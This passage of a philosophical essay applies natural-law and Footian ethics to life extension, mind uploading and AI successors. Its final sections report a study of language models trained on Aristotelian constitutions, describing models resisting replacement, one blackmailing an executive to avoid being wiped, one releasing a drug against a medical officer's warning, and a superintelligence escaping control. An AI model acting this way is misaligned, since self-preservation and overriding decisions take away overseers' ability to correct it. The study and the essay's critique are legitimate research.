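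*Transhumanism within the Natural Law* replies that counting to ten to control anger has the same problems. Some people get angrier as they count, and a mother who leaves the room to calm down when her baby needs her deserves no praise. Building a habit also changes the brain, and it would be strange to call a good habit less genuine because a treatment helped someone form it in 14 days instead of 21. This seems right about drugs that help people learn, but it doesn't apply to a drug that removes anger permanently, because nobody who takes it learns when anger is out of place.

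Eberl's test may also be too easy to pass. Suppose a woman's husband treats her with contempt, and she wants to stop resenting it because she believes that a good wife wouldn't. The drug would bring her feelings into line with her second-order desire. *Transhumanism within the Natural Law* recognises that a person's ethical outlook may itself be mistaken, and Foot's followers can explain what is wrong here. Her resentment is a sign that she lacks something human beings need from one another, and she would still lack it after taking the drug.

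*Transhumanism within the Natural Law* considers synthetic blood as a way to lengthen life. Blood that fights off common diseases raises few difficulties, since people naturally want to stay alive and medicine already helps them to. Blood that stops ageing is harder to assess, because people also want to have children and teach them, and these desires presuppose that one generation makes way for the next. Eberl's approach would probably favour extra healthy years as a physical enhancement, but someone who accepted that approach could still object to a treatment that left few children to teach.

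Aquinas, unlike Foot, also offers a final end common to all creatures. The moral theologian Brian Patrick Green argues that people with new powers might have a different nature and so different moral requirements, which is close to what Thompson says about Martians. Green fears that if human nature became changeable enough, nobody could learn how to live by reflecting on it. *Transhumanism within the Natural Law* answers that any new creature would still have its final end in God, and so a way of living that suited it and led it towards that end. This answer works only if Thomists are right about God. A follower of Foot who doesn't share their belief can judge only the choice to change human nature and the people who make it.

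### What an argument from nature can do

Kirkham defends the popular feeling that nature sets some limits to what people should do. The feeling is old, and people have had it about weaving and dyeing as well as in vitro fertilisation. Most bioethicists dismiss arguments based on this feeling, because no fact about nature can prove that a technology is wrong. Kirkham agrees that no such fact can, but thinks the critics misunderstand the arguments' purpose. On her view, an appeal to human nature already contains judgements about which human lives go well, and people should use it to begin a discussion of flourishing rather than to end one.

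Kirkham admits that this makes the argument circular. Like McDowell and Hursthouse, she thinks people can examine their ethical beliefs only from within, but she adds that any description of human nature must take account of what the sciences discover about human beings.

On Kirkham's defence, someone who says it is unnatural to live for 500 years is asking what old people are for, and whether anyone could stay married that long. Someone who objects to the anger drug is asking what anger does in a good life. These are better questions than whether the technology is safe and its users consent, and a discussion limited to those two would probably miss them. But a transhumanist can join the discussion too. She can say that human beings have always altered their own lives, that this is the most distinctive thing about them, and that a 500-year life would be one more example. Kirkham's defence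 gives her opponents no way to rule this out in advance, and Kirkham doesn't intend it to.

Goldin tries to get more definite answers from Nussbaum's capabilities approach, on which a just society lets its members develop and use certain basic human capacities. Nussbaum bases her list, which includes health, thought, emotion and play, on what people in many cultures have valued. Goldin prefers this to the method of Leon Kass, a critic of cloning, who treats widespread repugnance as evidence that something is wrong. People once felt repugnance at interracial marriage, so the feeling alone is weak evidence.

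Goldin approves of artificial limbs and of drugs that help patients achieve emotional balance. He rejects drugs that would make people immune to any unpleasant emotion, and is doubtful about engineering super-athletes, which might destroy sport as we know it. A drug that removed only anger falls between the two kinds of drug he considers, since its users could still feel grief and fear. Life extension is an even harder case. Goldin is inclined to agree with Kass that an immortal life wouldn't be a human one, and he suggests that growing old and facing death gracefully may themselves be uses of basic capacities. But people who lived for 500 years could still do both at a later age. Goldin and Nussbaum disagree about life extension although both accept the capabilities approach, which suggests that its list of capabilities leaves much to individual judgement.

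### A long series of small changes

Goldin sees a further problem, to which he writes that he has "no answer". Nussbaum's list records what people value now and have valued in the past. If technology altered people a little at a time, their idea of what a human life is might change too, and a later generation might draw up a different list.

The theologian Gerald McKenny, whom *Transhumanism within the Natural Law* cites with approval, recommends going slowly. People should use their present nature to imagine how it might be improved, make a modest change, and then reflect again. This is sensible advice for avoiding disasters, but following it could also change a form without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose that each generation adds five healthy years to the normal lifespan, for the ordinary human reason that people want to live longer. Nobody would call one such step a change of form,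 but 83 of them would raise the lifespan from 85 years to 500.

An objector can't point to the step at which people stopped living a human life, just as nobody can say in which generation the cave tetras acquired a form of their own. But she can say that wise people consider where a series of choices is leading as well as the next choice. By the fiftieth step, when people live to 335, they could notice that schools had closed and that few adults knew any children, and decide that they had gone far enough. But they would need to still care about such things, and each step would make that a little less likely.

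## Uploading minds and merging with machines

A woman who lived for 500 years would still be an organism that eats, sleeps and grows old. Some transhumanists want people to stop being organisms, and they present this partly as a way for humanity to avoid replacement. They reason that if machines are going to outdo every living thing, people should become machines. The New Atlantis quotes Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who expect a more competitive organism to crowd us out but call this "not the end of humanity, only its physical existence as a biological life form".

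### Two ways out of the body

Uploading means copying the organisation of a person's mind into a computer to create a being that thinks and remembers as the person did. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes one method, in which technicians freeze a brain, slice it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the results into a computer model. This destroys the brain, but a good enough scanner might record the same information without harming it.

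Merger joins a brain to a machine, or replaces the brain a little at a time. In the version Chalmers describes, a tiny device attaches to a neuron, learns to do what the neuron does, takes its place and moves on to the next. He counts this as gradual uploading. It is also the most complete kind of merger, because the person goes on talking and working while the machine replaces the brain.

Chalmers thinks people will probably have to give up their biological core in the long run to keep pace with nonbiological systems. Given a choice between gradual uploading and an increasingly slow body, he would happily upload. Olson describes other attractions of uploading in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. A person in a computer wouldn't fall ill or age, and could travel as easily as an email.

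### An animal that thinks

The Aristotelian objection is that a human being is a living animal, and thinking is one of the things this animal does. According to Closer To Truth's *Aristotle's Hylomorphism*, Aristotle treated the soul as the form of an organic body and awareness as a capacity of the living animal. On this view, a computer with a copy of a woman's memories doesn't carry on her life, because it never had the childhood recorded in those memories and it doesn't eat or grow. Aristotle also called one part of the intellect separate and everlasting, which fits poorly with this objection, but Foot's followers don't have to agree with him about that.

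Boyer and Meadows defend a version of this objection in *Thomas Aquinas*, though they are relaxed about enhancement. They think human reason is a way of being an animal, so a person with a much better memory is still a rational animal and therefore human. Following Aquinas, they even say that an ox that gained reason would be human. But they conclude that an uploaded mind, having lost its animality, would be neither human nor the same individual. Thompson would deny that the ox was human, since he thinks descent determines what kind of creature something is. On his view, an upload would not be human either, because it has no parents.

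Olson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Aristotle. You can't send a dog by telegraph, however much information about it you transmit. If we are organisms, scanning may leave the organism unharmed or destroy it, but either way it doesn't move into the computer, and nobody could truthfully say that the computer was once an embryo.

These arguments would hold even if uploads were conscious, and nobody knows whether they would be. Chalmers distinguishes properties that survive simulation from properties that don't. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer. He argues that consciousness survives simulation, as computing does. Even if he is right, being alive seems to be more like being wet, because a simulated stomach digests nothing. So a follower of Foot can accept that uploads would have experiences and still deny that they would be living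 human lives.

### The person as a pattern

Moravec holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and he calls the rest "jelly". "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved", he writes in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Olson quotes, compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks. The water keeps changing, like the matter in our bodies, but the pattern stays.

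If this is right, uploading might preserve much of what people care about. An upload of a retired judge could finish her book, keep a promise to a student and make up with her brother. It could be fair and patient for the same reasons she was. Unlike a system that engineers build from scratch, an upload at least starts from a human being, so a human life would have formed its sense of fairness.

Olson objects that nobody can be a pattern. Many things can share a pattern, as all copies of *Moby-Dick* share the same words in the same order. A pattern can't change, any more than the number seventeen can, but people do change, for example when they fall asleep. A person could be an *instance* of a pattern, but so is every object, and being one doesn't explain how a person could get into a computer.

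He also imagines two societies devoted to Wittgenstein, each with a scan of the philosopher's brain. The British want a replica they can question, because they think the man himself has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrians want to bring Wittgenstein himself back to attract visitors. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan, so believers in uploading seem unable to say why one result would be Wittgenstein and the other a copy.

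Transhumanists can reply that strict survival doesn't matter as long as the upload has everything we want from survival. Olson tests this with a thought experiment in which kidnappers scan your brain without harming it, create a computer person just like you, and let you choose which of the two they will torture. Even a completely selfish person would choose to have the computer person tortured, and Olson infers that uploading doesn't preserve what matters to us. He admits that his reactions to such cases may be mistaken. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, Olson (2022) returns to the question of whether uploading might be just as good for us even if it couldn't move us to a computer.

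The kidnapping case is about whether individuals survive. Humanity has always continued although individuals die, as children carry on after their parents. So the pattern view may explain how human practices could continue better than it explains how you could. Uploads could keep courts, libraries and chess clubs going, but Foot's followers will ask whether these would be the same practices among beings that didn't need them. A court that protected people's food and homes would have less to do among uploads, though it could still punish lying.

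### One per cent a year

Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain each month. In a slower case, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Ruth's brain each year from age 20 to 120, while her doctors keep the rest of her healthy. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, cites an estimate that replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days. Ruth's surgeons would replace about 27 a second.

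Each new part does exactly what the old one did, so Ruth behaves as she would have anyway. Chalmers argues that she would probably stay conscious, because it is hard to believe that her consciousness would disappear when one neuron was replaced, or that it would fade while she sincerely reported that nothing had changed. If he is right, does the human standard still apply to her?

At 120, Ruth still has a stomach, lungs and skin. She eats and breathes, and she could have had children at 35. Replacing her brain has removed little of what the Aristotelian objection relies on. Suppose the surgeons then replace the rest of her body just as gradually, until no part of her is organic. A naturalist could say that the human standard stops applying to her at some moment, that it applies less and less, or that it applies throughout.

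If the human standard stops applying to Ruth at some moment, her cruelty to her neighbour is a vice one day and not the next. It seems absurd that one more chip could release her from the standard. The naturalist might choose a less arbitrary moment, such as the death of the organism, but it is unclear when that happens if each artificial organ takes over before the old one fails. The naturalist would also have to say that Ruth no longer fell under the standard that made her promises binding, although she remembered making them.

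It seems more natural to say that the standard stops applying to Ruth gradually, as particular norms lapse one by one. This is clearer than saying that every norm weakens by degrees, since nobody knows what it would mean for her dishonesty to be 40 per cent of a vice. Temperance would lapse when she no longer has appetites, and courage if nothing can hurt her any more. Justice would probably remain the longest, since other people would still have to rely on her. This is quite plausible, but it is a problem for the naturalist. The norms left at the end would be those that apply to any being that can reason and deal with others, which is roughly how Kant understood morality.

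The claim that the standard applies throughout fits best with what Foot and Thompson say elsewhere. A blind owl is still an owl, and a man who has lost his stomach to cancer is still a human being. Ruth's parents were human, so she would be too. The naturalist would have to call her a human being who can't eat, grow or bear children, though she might be unusually kind.

The problem with this view is that something with no living parts would have a life form. Francescotti (2021), in *Animalism with Psychology*, points out that an animal seems to need a largely organic body, yet many people feel that we could survive gradual replacement by inorganic parts. He discusses a 2014 proposal by the philosopher Langford that we are animals but needn't always be. If so, Ruth could stop being an animal and still exist. The human standard would then have stopped applying to her after all, and the naturalist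 would again have to explain when.

Anyone who counts the wholly artificial Ruth as human must also explain why an upload of her wouldn't be. Weber answers that an object lasts only if its earlier states cause its later ones from within. A tree can replace its cells over many years, but if every cell were destroyed and replaced in an instant, we would have a new tree. In gradual replacement, the parts already in place help determine what comes next, while a scanned copy has too little of this causal connection to the original. So a naturalist can consistently accept what happens to Ruth and reject uploading by scan.

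Weber is answering Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who think the speed of replacement can't matter because any dividing line between slow and fast would be arbitrary. He treats speed as a sign of something more important, but doesn't specify exactly how slow the replacement must be.

Even if Ruth remains human, merger wouldn't keep humanity going for very long by Thompson's standard. If everyone did as she did, there might be human beings for thousands of years, but no more would be born. New people would come from factories or copying, without human parents. Humanity would end with Ruth's generation, much as it would if everyone freely stopped having children, though it would end later.

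Moravec doesn't promise that the pattern will last either. In another passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he says that immortals will have to discard parts of themselves to keep up with their competitors, until each is "a completely changed being" whose old memories lie in an archive. If he is right, people who merge with machines to escape replacement would gradually replace themselves.

### Have tools always made us?

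A common reply is that there was never a purely biological human being to protect. In *After The Human*, the religion scholar Mark C. Taylor writes that people and technologies are "constitutive prostheses of each other". Writing, for example, has long extended human memory. Taylor himself has type 1 diabetes and wears an AI-controlled device on his belt day and night to stay alive. He cites the physiologist J. Scott Turner, who thinks the structures that animals build are organs, just as kidneys are, so that a termite's nest is part of the termite. Brain implants would then continue something people have always done, and Taylor expects the result to be neither simply organic nor simply mechanical.

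Much of this is true, and a natural history of human beings would certainly mention tools. But Taylor can't safely do without his device, and no one thinks it has made him less human, so we can't separate using a tool from changing the user by asking whether the user can put the thing down.

A better way is to ask where the standard for judging the device comes from. The device on his belt works well if it keeps a creature that eats in good health, so his life form sets the standard. Writing is a good tool for someone who forgets things and wants to tell them to people who aren't there. A device that removed the need to eat or the possibility of forgetting would change the standard as well as meet it. Meeting a standard and changing it are different in kind, though one device could do both. Ruth's first chips serve a human being as her neurons did, but by the time the surgeons have replaced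 her stomach, the new parts have removed some of the needs that the old ones served.

The termite comparison also counts against replacement. A nest may well be an organ of the colony, but an empty nest isn't a colony. Taylor himself says that neither people nor technologies can exist apart from the other. If he is right, a world of machines without people would lack half of what he describes. His view supports a long partnership, with more implants than most of us would like, but not a future in which only the machines are left.

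### What merger could keep

Practical reason would survive best. Ruth could still ask whether something was worth doing and act on the answer, although she would have fewer things to deliberate about. Speech would survive too, as long as merged people still had separate minds.

Friendship could last for centuries, and a friend might be better company at 200 than at 20. Copying people would make friendship harder. Chalmers describes a man, Dave, whose upload exists alongside him, and thinks it natural that the biological Dave should keep his possessions and friends. The digital Dave would remember the same friendships but might be left without friends.

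Other goods depend on people being born, ageing and needing care. The New Atlantis argues that people's longings and duties change between 16 and 45 in ways inseparable from having a body. A grandmother who teaches a child to read knows roughly how much time she has left, and the child will one day decide how to look after her. People who never aged could teach, but nobody would take over from them, and they wouldn't need the patience that people learn by nursing a parent.

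Ruth would still have some of this, because she was once a baby and can be grateful to the people who fed her. A person assembled as an adult could know that human beings used to look after their young, and admire it, but would have no carers of their own to thank.

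## Whether an artificial successor can be good or defective of its kind

Unlike uploads, most of the successors Faggella and Sutton have in mind would not be copies of people. Engineers or other machines would build them from scratch. If Geach and Foot are right, we can't call such a machine good or defective until we know what kind of thing it is. It might be an artifact, good if it does what its makers wanted. It might be a new kind of living thing with its own form of life. Or it might share the human form of life, so that we could judge it as we judge one another.

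### Good by its makers' purposes

Crane and Sandler (2017), in *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness*, argue that Foot was right about the structure of moral judgement but wrong to treat it as a variety of natural goodness. On their account, judgements about toasters, oaks and people are all "kind evaluation", in which we judge a thing by the standard for its kind. An oak's standard comes from the life of oaks, whereas a toaster's comes from the intentions and expectations of the people who design and use toasters. A patch of ocean garbage also results from human activity, but nobody meant to make it, so there is no standard for a good one.

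The same thing can belong to more than one kind. Crane and Sandler mention guide dogs, which we judge largely by what we want from them, much as we judge toasters. A healthy dog may be good as a dog but bad as a guide dog because it chases every squirrel.

A successor judged as an artifact would be odd, because its purpose would be to replace the people whose purposes set its standard. If Faggella's engineers wanted a machine that surpassed humanity and they built one, it would be a good machine of its kind. Another company might build the same machine hoping for an obedient assistant, and would have to judge it defective. As with Geach's burglar, neither verdict gives anyone else a reason to want the machine.

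The standard that makers set for an artifact could still apply after they have died. Archaeologists can tell a good Roman lamp from a bad one, and robots built to look after a library could still do that job well when no readers were left. But if those robots then built new robots for their own purposes, the new ones would be good or bad by the older robots' purposes, and we would need some other standard to judge whether those purposes were good.

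The Lyceum Project, an Oxford initiative that draws on Aristotle, recommends that AI systems be built as intelligent tools. Under that policy, human life sets the standard for judging them, as it does for the device on Taylor's belt, and a tool that displaced its users would have failed at its job. But this is advice about what to build, and someone may ignore it.

Crane and Sandler think artificially intelligent moral agents are possible, and they take this as one reason why the kinds we judge morally aren't biological. So an AI system that could act for reasons might be a good or bad moral agent without being alive. This is close to the view that virtues bind every rational being, but they add that which traits count as virtues depends partly on the sort of creature and its surroundings. An agent that never slept and could run in thousands of copies might need rather different virtues from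 ours, and we would have to know how it lived to work them out.

### A life form of its own

Foot wrote that the way an individual organism should be depends on what it needs for "development, self-maintenance, and reproduction". Today's AI systems rely on people for nearly all of this. A language model is a file of numbers, which engineers store, copy and run on chips that other people supply with electricity. It also isn't clear whether the individual would be the file, each running copy of it, or a robot that one of the copies controls.

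Suppose a company sends mining robots to the Moon. They collect sunlight, replace their own worn parts and build more robots. A naturalist could describe their life much as Thompson describes a frog's: the miner turns its panels to the sun, digs ore, and builds another miner before its own motors fail. A miner that couldn't turn its panels would then be defective as a miner, whatever the company thought of it. Suppose also that the company wanted the robots to stop after a thousand tonnes, but a switch fails in one of them, and it goes on digging and building until its descendants fill a crater. The whole line is defective as company property, but it is doing very well as a kind of living thing, if it is one.

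Whether the miners are alive depends on what life is. Some theorists define it as autopoiesis, roughly a system's capacity to produce and maintain its own parts. The philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues that no machine can have this capacity, so no machine can be alive, and that without life there is no feeling or thinking. In *Artificial Forms of Life*, Sunday Grève (2023) takes no position on whether machines can be alive but gives some reasons to doubt Fuchs's argument. Biologists still disagree about what life is, and the idea of autopoiesis first appeared in the phrase "autopoietic machine". There may also be chemical environments in which silicon could do what carbon does on Earth.

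For Foot's followers, whether a machine is called "alive" may matter less than whether its parts and activities fit together into a life in which something can go wrong. The miners, unlike a trash heap, seem to meet this condition. Someone who thinks that life forms depend on a long evolutionary history could still object that the miners' way of living was designed.

This answer gives a successionist a standard that doesn't depend on human purposes. But a miner that meets the standard doesn't show that miners are better than people, just as a healthy rat doesn't show that rats are better than dodos. Nor does the standard guarantee anything about how the miners would treat us. Even if they could reason, justice might have no part in their lives, as with Thompson's Martians. A successor could therefore have no defects as a member of its kind and still be a disaster for humans.

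### Sharing the human form

Sunday Grève argues that machines could share the human form of life, and so be intelligent, conscious and sentient in just the way human beings typically are. He takes the phrase "form of life" from Wittgenstein and reads it as a pattern of activity that we can understand only together with its history and surroundings. Hoping, for example, is more than what happens in someone's head at the time. A man may sit in his room hoping that a friend will bring him some money, but if the same things happened in his head in a world without friends or money, he wouldn't be hoping for that. Similarly, a dog that has learned to howl on command isn't pretending to be in pain, because its life lacks the rest of what makes up pretending.

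Sunday Grève then imagines a different history, in which roughly equal numbers of humans and humanoid robots have always lived together. The robots sweat, sleep, get drunk and go through puberty, and perhaps differ from humans only in having something other than a brain in their heads. Nobody notices the difference for thousands of years. When somebody does, he thinks neither group would have a good reason to deny that the other could think or feel, because their words for thinking and feeling had always covered both. He says our own words developed among people who knew almost nothing about brains, so they should apply to such robots too. He asks us to imagine that a close friend's head pops open over dinner, revealing only wires, and that the friend calmly begins to explain. Few of us would conclude that the friend had never been conscious.

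John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that running a program is enough for understanding, thinks that if we found no brain in a humanoid's head, we would rightly decide it was an ingenious dummy. Sunday Grève attributes this reaction mostly to an emotional bias towards our own kind. He may be right about the cause, but, as he admits, a biased belief can still be true. His own example also draws on feelings, since it asks about an old friend rather than an unfamiliar machine.

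If the argument succeeds, a humanoid that broke its promises would be unjust in the same sense as a dishonest neighbour. Thompson would probably not accept this, because he ties a life form to descent, and a humanoid made in a workshop would have no human parents. The robots in the imagined history are a harder case for him, because they have working reproductive systems and have always mixed with humans. If the two groups had children together, they would by now share many ancestors.

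Sunday Grève deliberately sets a demanding standard for a machine to count as human. The machine would need our limits as well as our abilities, including limits on memory and speed of thought, and he accepts that any superhuman robot would seem to fall short. A machine that nearly met the standard would not count as partly human either. He denies that a dog's fear is an imperfect version of human fear, and he would presumably say the same about a care robot that resembled us closely but not completely. Such a robot would have its own artificial form of life.

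This is awkward for successionists, because machines that surpassed us as much as Faggella hopes wouldn't share our form, so they couldn't be better than us by its standard. If machines did share our form, they could be better people than we are by being more honest or more patient, but only in the way that some people are already better than others, which wouldn't entitle them to take our place.

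### Heirs as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose artificial heirs for a world in which humanity faces extinction, perhaps because of climate change or incurable viruses. They think humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and they don't want people to step aside. But if humans can't survive, they think something should carry on as much of that value as possible. Unless people had prepared heirs beforehand, the threat would have to develop slowly enough to leave time to build them, which a sudden nuclear war would not.

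Their model comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which a mother who fears that her sick daughter will die wants a robot, Klara, to learn to become the daughter. Some heirs would likewise observe a particular person and learn his or her posture, voice, knowledge, tastes and affections. Others would draw on typical or outstanding human experiences rather than copy anyone. All would share certain dispositions, presumably including rationality, an aversion to harming others and a tendency to appreciate what human beings appreciate.

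It is unlikely that anyone could build billions of such robots, so someone would have to choose whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether criminals should be left out, and whether writers should have priority because they can express a wide range of feelings. They also doubt that a population of kind, submissive Klaras would make the best society, since toughness sometimes helps people live together. They suggest leaving these choices to a machine-learning algorithm, because voters probably couldn't settle them in time and experts are biased. People could vote to adopt this method, but nobody could correct a mistake once humans were gone.

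But the algorithm would need to learn what counts as a good disposition from examples that somebody supplies, and Lavazza and Vilaça admit that both data and designers can be biased. A follower of Foot would add that AI successors might inherit a nurse's patience in a world where nobody fell ill, or a father's tenderness in a world without children. They would then accurately reproduce traits that are good in humans, but it is less clear that these traits would be good in them.

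Judged as artifacts, the heirs would be good if they preserved what their makers valued. They would fall well short of sharing our form, at least by the demanding test that the humanoids had to meet. But Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest giving them a limited lifespan, which would lead them to build new robots to follow them and so give them something like a life cycle. After many generations, they might be judged by the standard of their own way of living, and a disposition that their human makers had prized could become a defect. An aversion to harm might become a defect if robots had to compete for scarce energy, which Lavazza and Vilaça think could make them aggressive.

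The heirs would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of the value of human life, because they could act well even without moral motives and could continue the search for knowledge. They might even restart life from chemicals and guide it towards beings like us. Much of this rests on the claim that human extinction would be a loss for the universe, which Geach would reject. But Lenman suggests that people facing extinction could still want heirs who would remember them. Robots without consciousness probably could not satisfy that wish any better than a well-kept archive could.

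*AI Successors Worth Creating?* is a published commentary on the proposal. A follower of Foot would ask who would create the successors and why. A generation that truly had no other way to leave anything behind would be doing something understandable and perhaps admirable. But people who had created successors as a safeguard might work less hard to prevent the disaster. Lavazza and Vilaça also stretch the idea of an heir very far when they say that even a superintelligence that escaped control and destroyed humanity could count as a "super-successor", since humans made and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who had descendants after killing Abel. By that standard, almost any machine that outlived us would be our heir.

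### Models trained to be virtuous

The proposal assumes that engineers can give machines the dispositions they choose. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on Aristotle's ethics and then tested the resulting models. They used constitutional AI, a method in which a model answers a prompt, a model criticises and revises the answer using a written list of principles, and engineers then train a model on the revised answers.

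They wrote three such lists, or constitutions, of ten articles each. Under the virtuous constitution, based on the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the assistant should judge instructions instead of simply obeying them, and should refuse to degrade itself. Its ultimate good is defined as "the excellent exercise of rational assistance itself". The subordinate constitution is based on Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave in the *Politics*. Under it, humans set the assistant's ends, and the assistant should regard its dependence on humans as good for it. Under the generic constitution, the assistant should be helpful and harmless. The subordinate constitution thus comes close to treating the model as an intelligent tool, while the virtuous one gives it a good of its own.

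Del Pinal and colleagues ran two kinds of tests. The first were ordinary safety tests, including HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests about such things as weapons and cybercrime, and office scenarios in which an employer orders something that the company's own expert has called unlawful or unsafe. They used the second kind to look for traits that they think would endanger humanity in a far more capable system. In one of these, they asked models whether they would say each of 779 statements about such things as wanting power or accepting human monitoring. In another, they put models in 240 office scenarios where the models learned, for example, that the company was about to replace or restrict them.

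The first models were based on Mistral-7B, a small language model. After the most training, including examples about power and oversight, the virtuous version gave the risky answer to 53.5 per cent of the statements, compared with 37.1 per cent for the generic version and 15.4 per cent for the subordinate one. On HarmBench the order was reversed: the virtuous version gave harmful responses to 9.6 per cent of the requests, the generic one to 15.8 per cent and the subordinate one to 22.5 per cent. When a model that already had the generic training was trained further with the virtuous constitution, its risky answers rose from 32.3 to 52.9 per cent. With the subordinate constitution they fell to 14.6 per cent.

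They then repeated most of the tests on two larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral-Large. They left out the generic constitution but included a control model trained only on helpful answers, with no constitution.

| Test (per cent of cases) | Base model | Control | Virtuous | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the risky answer about power, oversight and so on | Qwen3.5-35B | 49.8 | 49.7 | 29.1 |
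| | Mistral-Large | 60.3 | 51.1 | 35.6 |
| Acted against a decision about itself | Qwen3.5-35B | 54.3 | 51.2 | 29.3 |
| | Mistral-Large | 51.6 | 42.5 | 20.2 |
| Complied with a harmful request (HarmBench) | Qwen3.5-35B | 11.1 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| | Mistral-Large | 35.0 | 14.0 | 20.7 |
| Authorised a harmful act for an employer | Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 8.5 | 63.0 |
| | Mistral-Large | 78.2 | 63.3 | 82.9 |

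The virtuous models scored much higher than the subordinate ones on the risky traits but were clearly safer in the ordinary sense. The subordinate Qwen model authorised a harmful act in 63 per cent of cases. This is a serious objection to making obedience the main virtue of a machine, because an obedient machine is only as good as the people who use it.

The control models make the paper's title harder to defend. On both larger models, the virtuous training left the risky traits about where they were or reduced them. Most of the gap between the virtuous and subordinate models therefore comes from the subordinate training, which reduced those traits much further. The main exception is a test in which another AI system, playing a colleague, pressed the Qwen models over several turns to give up something such as computing power or the freedom to act without approval. On a ten-point scale of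 how firmly the models resisted, the virtuous model averaged 5.95, the control 4.83 and the subordinate model 3.85. Even on Mistral-7B, the claim that more training in virtue brings more risk depends partly on the measurement. Under a second way of classifying the answers, the share of risky answers from the virtuous models trained on power and oversight fell from 57.5 per cent to 55.1.

The tests also use a broad notion of risk. Wanting to be more creative or more intelligent counts as a risky trait, and statements expressing these wishes were among those the virtuous models endorsed most often. In the office scenarios, a model that politely asked its employer to reconsider got the same score as one that resorted to blackmail, though a good employee might well make such a request and would never blackmail anyone.

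One virtuous model did resort to blackmail. It learned that an executive was about to wipe it, found emails about his affair, and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan. Its instructions were to put business results above strict ethical constraints, but its constitution forbade manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerability. In another scenario, the virtuous Qwen model released a drug despite a medical officer's warning in 48.3 per cent of runs. These are failures of virtue by any standard, including Aristotle's. So the study is evidence about the dispositions of models that learned from a text about virtue, and much weaker evidence about what a virtuous machine would do. When Del Pinal and colleagues replaced the ten articles with a single sentence, such as "Be virtuous", the Qwen model was about as safe in the ordinary sense and acted against decisions about itself less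 often, in 43.7 per cent of cases, down from 51.2.

The constitution may also misdescribe virtue. It commends helping people to the extent that this lets the assistant exercise its own excellence, whereas a generous person helps because somebody needs it. A virtuous person can also accept being overruled. A good judge gives her reasons, accepts that a higher court can reverse her decision, and doesn't feel degraded when it does. A constitution could prescribe both independent judgement and this kind of acceptance, which together differ from the slave's obedience and from the stubbornness found in the tests.

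Del Pinal and colleagues say that they measured dispositions, not ultimate goals, and that capable virtuous machines might decide to let us flourish. Their argument that our safety conflicts with the machines' well-being depends on the assumption that some conditions of flourishing hold for rational agents in general, including freedom to pursue their own projects and protection from arbitrary interference. They take these conditions from Aristotle, Hursthouse, Rawls and Nussbaum, who were writing about human beings. People need such freedom partly because they have one life and other people can take control of it. A system that engineers can pause, copy and restore may not need it, or may need something else that nobody has thought of. Del Pinal and colleagues accept that other ways of flourishing are possible, but they suspect that any that removed the conflict would amount to subordination.

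If today's models are still artifacts, both Aristotelian constitutions are mistaken about them. A model with no life that can go well or badly loses nothing by obeying and has no flourishing to protect from people who would switch it off.
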